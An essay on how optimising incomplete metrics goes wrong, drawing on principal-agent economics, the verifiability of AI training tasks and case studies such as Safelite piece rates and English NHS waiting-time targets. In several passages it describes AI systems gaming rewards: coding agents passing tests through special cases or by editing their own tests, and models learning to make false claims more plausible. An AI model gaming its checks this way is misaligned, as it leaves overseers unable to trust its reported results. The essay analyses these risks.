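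Economists ask a similar question about employees. In their standard principal-agent model, the principal, such as an employer, cannot observe the agent's effort, so pay has to depend on something measurable. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, or one task with several aspects. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and writing, in favour of basic skills. A bonus in such a job affects both how hard people work and what they work on.

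Suppose that pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured work, and that the agent does some unmeasured work without any bonus. Let *v*<sub>1</sub> be the value to the principal of one more unit of measured work, *v*<sub>2</sub> the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and *k* the number of units by which unmeasured work falls when the agent does one more unit of measured work. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

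*v*<sub>1</sub> − *k* × *v*<sub>2</sub>.

The best bonus equals the value of an extra unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If both kinds of work are worth 1 per unit and each unit of measured work displaces 0.4 units of unmeasured work (*k* = 0.4), the best bonus is 0.6. If the unmeasured work is worth 3, the best bonus is −0.2, so the principal should discourage the measured work even though it is useful in itself. If the two kinds of work help each other, *k* is negative. With *k* at −0.4 and both values back at 1, the best bonus is 1.4, more than the measured work alone is worth. If the agent is risk-averse, noise in the measure moves the best bonus closer to zero.

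To predict whether optimising an incomplete metric will do harm, one therefore has to know how increasing the measured part affects the unmeasured part. This effect may differ between tasks that use the same metric. An agent that gets tests to pass by adding special cases makes the code harder to read, so *k* is positive. If the tests are so varied that the easiest way to pass them is a simple general solution, *k* may be negative.

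In the paper's most extreme result, a homeowner hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without any care is worthless. Without a bonus, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and care. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor puts all the hours into speed. The best contract is therefore a fixed price with no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for timely completion, while similar clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. This pattern is consistent with their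 model but does not prove it. Economists have since tested the model in real workplaces.

A tiny bonus is enough to cause all the harm in this example because the contractor finds the two kinds of work perfectly interchangeable. The example also assumes the contractor takes some care without being paid for it. A language model may have similar habits, learned from text written by people. A model that has learned from good programmers may write readable code without being rewarded for it, but training on test results alone does nothing to reinforce the habit.

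### Distortion as an angle

Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that paying an agent based on something other than the principal's objective will generally not produce the best possible effort, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. His later paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), describes a performance measure by its risk, which comes from noise in the measure, and its distortion, which is how far it pulls effort away from the direction that creates value.

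One can picture distortion as the angle between two arrows. One arrow represents how much each action adds to the principal's value, and the other represents how much each action adds to the metric. The metric is undistorted if the arrows point the same way, and rewarding it is useless if they are at right angles. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that when actions are independent and equally costly, and the agent doesn't mind risk, the best contract achieves a share of the attainable surplus equal to the squared cosine of the angle. Surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort.

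Take two actions, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>. Value is *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>, the metric is *a*<sub>1</sub>, and effort costs half the sum of the squares of the two actions. The best plan is to set both actions to 1, for a value of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. If the principal pays *b* for each unit of the metric, the agent chooses *a*<sub>1</sub> = *b* and *a*<sub>2</sub> = 0. The surplus is then

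*b* − *b*²/2.

The arrows (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart. The squared cosine of 45 degrees is one half, which matches the share of the attainable surplus that the principal gets by setting *b* to 1. The next table adds a complete metric, *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>, for comparison.

| Incentive strength *b* | Surplus, metric *a*<sub>1</sub> | Surplus, metric *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> |
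|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −3 |

The arrangement does more harm than good once *b* exceeds 2, where the surplus falls below zero. The harm comes from effort that costs more than it produces, not from the metric's incompleteness, since the complete metric gives an even larger loss beyond the same point. Leaving out *a*<sub>2</sub> halves the benefit of a well-chosen incentive but doesn't turn it into a loss, because the agent puts no effort into *a*<sub>2</sub> even when *b* is zero, so there is none to take away. An incomplete metric can destroy what it omits only if that was already there, like the contractor's care or the community's well-being.

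By the same arithmetic, a principal using a metric that counts four of five equally important actions can achieve four fifths of the attainable surplus. Giving an action a rough weight can be almost as good as giving it the exact one. If the metric in the example gave the second action half the weight it deserves, the principal could achieve 90% of the attainable surplus, instead of the 50% possible when the metric omits that action.

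Budde also shows where the angle is misleading. In his example, only the first action has value but the metric rewards both equally, so the angle is again 45 degrees and the expected share is one half. But if each action makes the other easier, the principal can achieve three quarters. The effort a metric induces matters more than how closely the metric resembles the goal, and that effort depends on how the actions affect each other. The same is true of *k* in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula.

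### Where the two traditions differ, and what they advise

Both traditions conclude that completeness matters and that the harm depends on how hard one optimises. In the recommendation example and the table above, optimising an incomplete metric moderately does good, but optimising it to an extreme does harm. The contractor example is an exception, because even the slightest optimisation does harm there.

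The traditions differ in what limits the optimiser. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, only the budget does, so the robot continues until the omitted attributes are at their minimum. The economists' agent dislikes effort, so it stops when more work is no longer worth the bonus, and the principal can choose that point by setting the bonus. AI training has a rough equivalent in the penalty for departing from the starting model, because a weaker reward relative to the penalty means a smaller change. The similarity is limited to this effect, because nobody suffers the penalty as a loss and the surplus figures don't apply to AI training.

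In the economists' models, noise is also a reason for weaker incentives, because employees dislike uncertain pay and employers have to compensate them for it. This reason doesn't apply to an AI system, which receives no wages. That doesn't undermine the main results, since Holmstrom and Milgrom say that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis, and the fixed price for the contractor is best even without it. Noise is still a problem in AI because optimising a noisy measure selects for lucky errors.

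When an important part of the goal cannot be measured, the economists' main advice is to reward the measurable part less, sometimes not at all. For a coding agent, this could mean using test results to reject broken changes without also training the agent to maximise its pass rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. A developer could let an agent optimise the running time of a function whose correct output is already fixed, and leave the design of the library to people or to a system trained in some other way. This works only if the tasks can be separated, which is difficult here because whoever makes a function fast also decides how readable it is.

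Judgment can also supplement the metric. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* describes how employers use subjective assessments to offset the distortions of imperfect objective measures. The two can reinforce each other, but if the objective measure is nearly perfect, an informal promise to reward good judgment stops being credible, because the firm could break it and still rely on a good contract. This problem arises because employees distrust their employer, so it has no obvious equivalent in training a model.

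Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead focus on controlling how the optimiser affects the attributes that the proxy omits. If it could hold all of them constant, any gain in a suitably built proxy would be a real gain. They admit that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Their alternative is for people to watch the results, replace the proxy as their priorities change, and switch the system off when no proxy helps any more. This requires the system to change things slowly enough for people to react. Neth objects that choosing each new proxy requires measuring the attributes that people could not measure in the first place, and prefers the weaker rule of stopping once things get worse.

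## Which features of a task are said to make its metric trustworthy?

Neth's rule of stopping once things get worse works only if someone notices that they have got worse, which is easy in some tasks and very hard in others. Writers on AI, psychology and management have each listed features that make a task's results easy to judge or learn from, but for different purposes. The AI writers wanted to know what a system can learn, the psychologists when to trust an expert's intuition, and the management scholars how to keep an organisation on course. A task that AI can easily learn may therefore still lack a valid metric, even though the lists look alike.

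### What makes a task trainable

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. Wei claims that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He names five properties that matter.

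- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check correlates as closely as possible with the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Training consists of many small adjustments, and Wei argues that these properties let developers make more of them and learn more from each. Developers can also create some of the properties in advance. For example, an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check. As evidence, Wei points out that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most benchmarks. But he adds that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so there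 are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare them with.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He says that a system can practise a task if the environment is resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills carry over from what the system has practised.

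### What makes an expert's judgment trustworthy

People who learn from experience, like models in training, adjust to whatever feedback they get. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" if feedback is absent or biased. His examples, quoted in the blog post *is teaching a wicked game*, are a meteorologist, who soon finds out whether it rained, and an emergency room doctor, who must decide quickly and rarely learns what happened to the patients later.

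Feedback can also be fast and frequent but misleading. Hogarth retells a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who was remarkably good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease himself.

In a later paper, *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, Hogarth and two co-authors compare the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they apply it. The environment is kind if the two match. By this definition, a metric that is valid until it is used to steer a system creates a wicked environment, because developers learn how well it works from ordinary outputs and then apply it to outputs that training has changed. Brooker (2019), an engineer, takes up the idea in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* and concludes that "we must build kind systems",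 which assumes that kindness is partly a matter of design.

Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had a chance to learn its regularities through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. The second condition depends on the first because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Collins, in *Expertise*, contrasts chess and poker with the stock market, where prices should already reflect any public information an expert could use. Luck decides many hands of poker, but good play still reliably improves a player's chances.

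An expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he still felt certain. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. Developers who use an expert's verdict as a metric therefore need to know the expert's record and how the expert learned.

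### What makes an organisation controllable by numbers

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (William Ouchi, 1979) classifies work by whether managers can measure its outputs and whether they understand the process that produces them. In a fashion boutique, managers can count sales even though nobody can say exactly what makes a good buyer, so they can control the work by its results. In a tin can factory, they know exactly what each worker should do, so they can control the work by watching it. In a research laboratory, neither method works well, so they have to choose people who share the organisation's values.

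Geert Hofstede's *Management Control of Public and Not-for-Profit Activities* (1981) uses four criteria to determine how an activity can be controlled: whether its objectives are unambiguous, whether its outputs are measurable, whether managers know the effects of their interventions, and whether the activity repeats. Routine control by targets and corrections suits only activities that meet all four. If the effects are unknown but the activity repeats, managers can learn by trial and error. If they cannot measure outputs, they have to rely on judgment. If people disagree about the objectives, control becomes political.

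James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) sorts government agencies by whether managers can observe outputs (the work staff do) and outcomes (how that work changes the world). Managers of a tax office can observe both, while those in many schools can observe neither very well. In a peacetime army, officers can watch soldiers train but cannot see whether they would win a war. In wartime, they can see who won a battle but not what each soldier did. What managers can observe in the same organisation can therefore change with circumstances. Wilson based these categories on examples, and other researchers later tested them with surveys.

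The table compares the lists against the six task features introduced earlier, with a final row for anything that fits none of them.

| Feature | AI | Human judgment | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the goal | Wei: objective truth | None | Hofstede: unambiguous objectives |
| Completeness of measurement | None | Hogarth: feedback not missing | Ouchi and Hofstede: measurable outputs; Wilson: observable outcomes |
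| Cost and accuracy of checking | Wei: fast, scalable, low noise; Karpathy: rewardable | Hogarth: accurate feedback; Kahneman and Klein: unequivocal feedback | None |
| Speed of feedback | Wei: fast to verify; Karpathy: efficient | Kahneman and Klein: rapid feedback | None |
| Repeatability | Karpathy: resettable, efficient | Kahneman and Klein: long practice | Hofstede: repetition |
| Separation of the system from its score | None | None | None |
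| Other | Wei: continuous reward | Kahneman and Klein: predictable environment | Ouchi: understood process; Hofstede: known effects; Wilson: observable work |

None of the lists includes the requirement that a system be unable to tamper with what determines its score. An agent with permission to edit its tests can do this, whereas a meteorologist can't change the weather to improve her forecasting record. Neither AI list includes completeness, which means that the metric covers everything people want from the output. The organisational lists come closer, but an output can be measurable even if the measure leaves out some of what people want.

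The AI lists also leave out whether people understand how to do the task. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this understanding, but developers who know how to do the task well can more easily recognise when a system has reached a high score in the wrong way.

### Trainable is not the same as validly measured

Wei and Karpathy describe which tasks people can train AI on, not which metrics are valid. Of Wei's five properties, only low noise concerns how closely the metric tracks quality, so a metric can have the other four and still be wrong. Even a low-noise metric may stop tracking quality once an AI system is optimised for it.

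Suppose a company trains a system to plan delivery routes. Everyone agrees that the best route is the one with the least driving, and the metric is the total straight-line distance between stops. A computer can calculate this continuous score instantly for thousands of routes. For routes planned by experienced drivers, it closely matches the distance driven. But suppose one round has 20 stops on each bank of a river. Neighbouring stops are 150 metres apart, each stop is 100 metres from the one opposite, and every crossing requires a 6-kilometre drive via a bridge.

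| Route | Straight-line distance | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| Along one bank, then back along the other | 5.8 km | 11.7 km |
| Zigzag, crossing at every pair of stops | 4.85 km | about 123 km |

The zigzag gets the best possible score, and no sensible driver would have included it in the data that made the metric look accurate.

Something similar happens on online platforms. *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication* (Cunningham, 2023) notes that simple hate-speech filters that look for particular words seem much more accurate on existing data than they are in use, because users change their wording to evade them. Filters built on language models catch many of these changes, so a better check does help.

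Wei gives a website like Instagram as an example of easy checking. A team of engineers needs years to write the code, but he says any layperson can quickly verify that the site works properly. A layperson can see whether photos load and messages arrive, but not whether a stranger could download private photos, whether the site would cope with a million visitors at once, or whether a new programmer could change the code without breaking it. Wei could reply that he only meant that the site works for its visitors, or that a check that misses security is not low-noise. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that the layperson's check covers only part of what the site's owners want. An AI system trained on that check would get the same reward for a site that leaks private photos as for one that keeps them safe.

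Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. He is right that people can train AI to increase watch time, since a platform can count minutes automatically for any number of users. But as the YouTube case suggested, minutes watched may be a poor measure of whether viewers are satisfied.

For some tasks, the metric is both easy to train on and valid. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions by guessing and checking, has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. The metric is the size of the outer hexagon, which is exactly what mathematicians want to minimise. If the check for overlaps is exact, a better score means a better solution, however the system found it. Other metrics are valid but nearly useless for training. Another of Wei's examples is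 testing a new diet. Researchers could get a trustworthy answer by following people for years, but a developer could hardly wait that long for each reward.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Wei acknowledges that checking an answer is sometimes no easier than producing it. He notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that checking the sum of two very long numbers is about as much work as adding them. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a forum post, discusses how often checking is harder. Its example is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial to do, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

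One participant replies that people who delegate work don't have to accept every correct answer. If someone gives them a program and they can't tell whether it halts, they can ask for a simpler one. In everyday life, reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it.

Another participant answers that people mostly delegate work that is easy to check, so everyday experience is a biased sample. Checking becomes hard when someone may be trying to deceive the checker, or when the checker has to rule out every problem. Reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and writing secure software is easier than verifying that it is secure. The first participant accepts the point about software but argues that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so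 AI systems could help people check each other's work. A third objects that fixing one confirmed flaw after another never shows that none are left.

Both sides have a point, because the difficulty of checking an answer depends on exactly what the task asks for. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product, which is practically impossible, though checking the right answer takes a split second. A commenter on the forum post describes a task where checking is harder than producing the answer. Anyone can produce a number that is the product of two large primes, but a person who sees only the number would have to factor it to check. If the task also requires giving the two primes, checking is easy again. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, similarly recommends asking a language model for both an answer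 and a way to verify it.

This remedy doesn't work for some goals. A program can pass a thousand tests and still have a flaw that one more example would reveal. Security and correctness on every input require that there be no such flaws, but a metric based on tests can only check a sample of cases. Rejecting everything unclear reduces accepted errors but also throws out some good work, and it doesn't help if the flaw is in something that looks simple.

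### Properties settled by judgment and by the world

Cunningham divides properties into internal and external ones. Internal properties depend only on the content, such as whether a picture contains nudity or a joke is funny. External properties depend on facts outside it, such as whether a picture is a real photograph or a claim is true. Human judgment settles internal properties and is easy to obtain, while checking a fact about the world may take a lot of work.

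He expects platforms to be able to filter almost perfectly by internal properties, even if the people who post have the same classifier, because a more accurate classifier leaves fewer mistakes for them to find. He expects filtering by external properties to fail, because forgers can keep adjusting a fake until it is indistinguishable from the real thing. Similarly, a training algorithm that rewards a model for claims that seem true to a reader who cannot look them up may teach the model to make false claims more plausible.

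Even when a metric measures an internal property, optimising for it changes what people or systems produce. Cunningham predicts that if a platform removes every photo that more than half of raters would call nude, people will upload photos that 49% of them would call nude. Human judgment also determines whether an output is good only when that judgment is itself the goal. A joke is funny if people laugh, but a legal memo that impresses its readers may still cite cases that don't exist.

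Cunningham later listed whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify, and whether it fulfils its specification as hard to verify. A coding agent's test results are likewise easy to verify, but much of what maintainers want is not.

### Messy tasks

Karpathy expects tasks that are hard to verify to lag behind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, offer some evidence on this. They tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person, usually by timing people. They then gave the tasks in the two longer-running of their three sets a "messiness" score from 0 to 16, one point for each of 16 features. Several of these are roughly the opposite of features in the table:

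- the agent cannot check its answer during the task without considerable work;
- it cannot easily return to the starting point;
- part of the scoring is hidden, in a way that makes the best course of action uncertain;
- it is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect.

The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In the larger of the two sets, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8% lower than the task's length alone would predict. Agents often struggled to tell whether their solution was correct when they had no tests or answer-checking script. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length involved guessing a hidden function when every probe carried a penalty.

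But agents did not improve more slowly on messier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier groups. This is some evidence against Karpathy's expectation, but not a strong test of it, because the researchers could score all the tasks automatically.

Kwa and colleagues caution that they chose the features partly because they expected them to make tasks harder for the agents of the time. When they made one task messier by giving files meaningless names and the agent a vaguer instruction, the time people took rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original wording had led the model to search for a phrase that did not match the report's name.

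The predictions from task length are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's measure with 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. The original method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with task length, so some of the apparent effect of messiness could come from errors in the predictions.

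Messiness scores measure how hard a task is for an agent, not how well the task's score measures the goal. For example, one of the 16 features adds a point only when an agent could meet the stated conditions with a useless answer and the scoring would catch it. One such answer is a language model that is accurate enough but takes a minute to produce each word. If the scoring misses such answers, the task counts as less messy, even though its score is less valid.

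## Where has managing people by numbers worked, and where has it failed?

Employers and governments managed people by numbers long before anyone used numbers to train AI systems. Researchers have compared how people work with and without a reward for raising a number, and some have also measured the parts of the work that the number didn't capture. Their studies show what happens to a metric once someone's pay or job depends on it, which we could only infer from the lists of task features.

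### Windscreens and unpaid repairs

Fitting car windscreens suits payment by results unusually well. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied the Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, which used to pay its installers by the hour. During 1994 and 1995 it gradually moved them to a piece rate, which averaged $20 for each piece of glass they fitted. It guaranteed about $11 an hour to anyone whose weekly earnings fell below that rate. The gradual change let Lazear follow most installers under both systems. His records covered 3,707 people over 19 months.

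Installers fitted 2.69 units per eight-hour day under hourly pay and 3.23 under the piece rate. This simple comparison ignores changes in the weather, which affects demand for glass, and the arrival of new managers. After adjusting for month and year, Lazear puts the gain at 36%. When he also compared installers only with their own earlier records, it was 20%. (He reads both figures directly off a logarithmic scale. Exact conversion gives about 43% and 22%.)

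Much of the remaining gain came from a change in who worked there. More people left after the switch, but the most productive installers did not, and the company could attract others like them. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60%, almost entirely because people who took a lot of it left and people who took less replaced them. The piece rate changed both what installers did and who the installers were, much as a developer can both train a model and choose between models.

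A count of windscreens doesn't show whether they were fitted well, so the multitask model predicts careless work. Safelite had two arrangements to prevent this. Most faults soon showed up as broken windscreens, and the company could easily tell who had fitted them. Under the first arrangement, the installer had to replace the windscreen in their own time and pay for the new glass before getting any more paid jobs. At about three windscreens a day, one repair took about two and a half hours of unpaid work. Under the second, the shop gave the repair to one of its workers at random, again without pay. Everyone knew who had done the original job, and colleagues pressed anyone who caused too many repairs to improve or resign.

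Safelite still counted windscreens fitted, but an installer's long-run earnings depended on whether those windscreens held. Lazear's paper gives no defect rates, so it shows how Safelite protected quality but not how well this worked. He warns that Safelite is a single company, and one where the case for piece rates was especially strong, because output was easy to measure and managers could detect faults and assign blame. Measurement also cost little, because Safelite had originally installed the computer system that counted the units for other purposes, such as managing its stock of glass.

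### When nobody can trace a fault

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) examined what happens without such protection. The study covered 126 people in five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian, who did simple jobs such as packaging wall clocks or fitting parts into clock modules. Managers recorded how much each person produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and kept no record of who had made the inspected ones.

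Sessions typically lasted three days. After a baseline period, half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit they made beyond an hourly target. The others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit in secret and record who had made each mistake. The workers had no reason to think that anyone was checking their work more closely than usual.

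The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% compared with the encouraging letter, but it raised the defect rate by 72.4%. The defect rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number a worker could have made. Together, these averages imply that workers made about twice as many mistakes per hour.

Whether the factories were worse off depends on how common defects were to begin with. The next table applies the two percentages to invented starting defect rates, assuming each unit can have at most one defect.

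| Faulty units without the bonus | Good units without the bonus | Good units with the bonus, in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 114 |
| 16 in 100 | 84 | 84 |
| 30 in 100 | 70 | 56 |

If one unit in a hundred was faulty, the bonus led to many more good units and one extra faulty one. If 30 in a hundred were faulty, it led to fewer good units than before, which is proxy failure. Hong and colleagues found that workers neglected what the metric left out, but they did not study whether the bonus was profitable, so their result doesn't show that the metric was a bad one to use.

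The averages also combine two groups of workers who responded very differently. Among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among those already paid a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7%, and the change in the defect rate was not statistically significant. The journal version by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise reports a significant loss of quality only for workers on a flat wage.

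This doesn't make piece rates harmless. In the researchers' own model, people on a piece rate already put more effort into quantity and less into quality than they would on a flat wage, so a bonus has less effect on either. If the model is right, the piece rate may have lowered quality long before the experiment began. The experiment can't show whether it did, because the two groups worked in different factories and did different jobs. A developer who adds a second reward to a heavily trained AI model and sees no new problems should be equally careful, because the first reward may already have caused the same problems.

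Quality held up better in similar work where other people could see it. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe. Workers showed no sign of giving up quality for a quantity bonus. Hong and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor in which a journal paid academics to review papers before a deadline. The reviews arrived faster, and the quality of the recommendations to the editor, who knew who the reviewers were, did not change. The reports to the papers' authors, who did not know, became slightly shorter.

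Neither payment depended on quality. People took care anyway, probably because someone they would deal with again could see their work and knew it was theirs. The harm from an incomplete metric therefore depends partly on who can see what it leaves out. A maintainer who reads every change can be that observer for a coding agent, but only if the maintainer's verdict affects what the agent does next.

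### Teachers and doctors

Holmstrom and Milgrom developed their model in response to a dispute over whether paying teachers by test scores would make them neglect everything else. Hong and colleagues cite two experiments in which bonuses for teachers improved pupils' results on the rewarded measures without harming results on the unrewarded ones. Kremer, Glewwe and Ilias ran one in Kenya, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman ran the other in India. The teachers may have had effort to spare, or teaching for the rewarded measures may have helped with the others.

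These results are encouraging, but they cover only outcomes that researchers could test. They don't rule out a loss of curiosity or creative thinking, which also worried critics of test-based pay. The effects may also differ between pupils. When Fryer and Holden paid pupils directly for doing well academically, they found harmful side effects among low achievers but not among high achievers.

Some incentives in American health care seem to have changed very little. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal found that performance pay had no noticeable effect on either rewarded or unrewarded aspects of care at health maintenance organisations, insurers that also arrange their members' treatment. Other studies found no significant effect on hospitals certified for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. James, whom Hong and colleagues also cite, suggests this was because the hospitals already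 had to publish measures of their quality. If that is right, paying hospitals for good scores adds little when the scores already affect their reputations.

### Waiting times in England

A much bigger experiment in England relied heavily on reputation. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the targets that the government set for the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's tax-funded health system. From 2001 the government published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, an organisation that runs part of the service, such as a hospital or an ambulance fleet (Bevan and Hood, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, 2006). The ratings combined about 50 kinds of target, but a few key ones mattered most. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", a poor rating meant public shame, and managers could lose their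 jobs.

Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using A&E. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. The worst reached nearly 70% after the consequence of missing the target changed, when it began to count towards their star ratings.

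Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not use star ratings. By March 2003, English hospitals reported that practically nobody on their waiting lists had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. The figures were 10% of patients on the waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, and reported waits in those three countries had not generally improved. This is strong evidence that the ratings reduced reported waits, but weaker evidence that patients actually waited less, because English hospitals also had the strongest reason to make their numbers look good.

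Patients' own reports suggest that waits in A&E really did get shorter. In a survey for 2002/03, 69% of patients said they had spent less than four hours there, and two years later 77% did. But the official figure for the second year was 96%, so it was either too high or measured something other than the wait patients experienced. The National Audit Office, which checks central government's spending, also found evidence that patients had become more satisfied as they spent less time in A&E.

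Some of the gap came from false or adjusted records. An inspection of ambulance trusts found evidence that a third of them had "corrected" response times. In those trusts, the number of recorded responses spiked at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. This could add only as many successes as there were near misses. Less obviously, loose definitions let a trust change its result without changing its response times or how it recorded them. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%, and it was unclear when the clock started.

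Some hospitals also left patients in ambulances outside A&E, where waiting time wasn't counted, until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Those ambulances couldn't answer other calls while they waited. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, so staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, hospitals commonly brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period in which A&E performance counted.

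The worst documented harm came from neglecting care that no target covered. A major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Its incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and a parliamentary committee thought the true number was probably higher. This is the displacement in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, where the neglected work is worth far more than the work that replaces it.

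Waiting times in England were open to misreporting, even though they seem like an ideal metric. People agree that shorter is better, waits are cheap to measure, and the results appear within hours or months. But the organisations being assessed supplied most of the data, and nobody systematically audited it. Bevan and Hood note that a government eager to report success had little reason to check. When auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts, they found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Across the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations seem to have gamed the targets, though this range is only a rough guide because much of the evidence was found by chance.

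People still disagree about whether the system worked overall. LSE, the university where Bevan worked, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that it did, because it made managers concentrate on waiting times, which fell sharply. Bevan and Hood are more cautious, saying that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, or how much worse care became where there were no targets. Timmins is probably right about waiting times alone, since patients' reports improved as well. But the ratings were a poor guide to the quality of treatment. One study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

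Bevan and Hood also give an extreme example of a signal that would probably be reliable only while doctors didn't know it was being used. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check of deaths at family practices, applied to old records, would have identified him in 1988. But he seems to have stopped killing whenever he had reason to think he was under suspicion, so Bevan and Hood expect that he would have stayed below any threshold he knew about.

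### Counting how much AI people use

The NHS targets at least measured something patients cared about, but some companies have recently ranked their staff by how much they use AI. Success (2026), a business magazine, reports that Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and kept internal leaderboards of token consumption (tokens are the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model reads or writes). Some employees admitted to having the company's own AI tool do pointless tasks to raise their totals. The magazine credits the Financial Times for some of these details.

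Amazon said that usage figures would not count in performance reviews, but one employee said that tracking usage creates "perverse incentives" and that some people are very competitive about it. At Meta, employees built their own dashboard to rank about 85,000 colleagues. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per person. It came down after the public learned about it.

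Neither example shows what share of the usage was useless, but both show how little a good measuring process can guarantee. A token count is exact, instant and almost free, three features that make a metric easy to optimise, and employees didn't need to falsify anything. But tokens measure what goes into the work rather than what comes out of it, so anyone can use them up without producing anything of value, whereas installers can only raise their count by putting a windscreen in a car.

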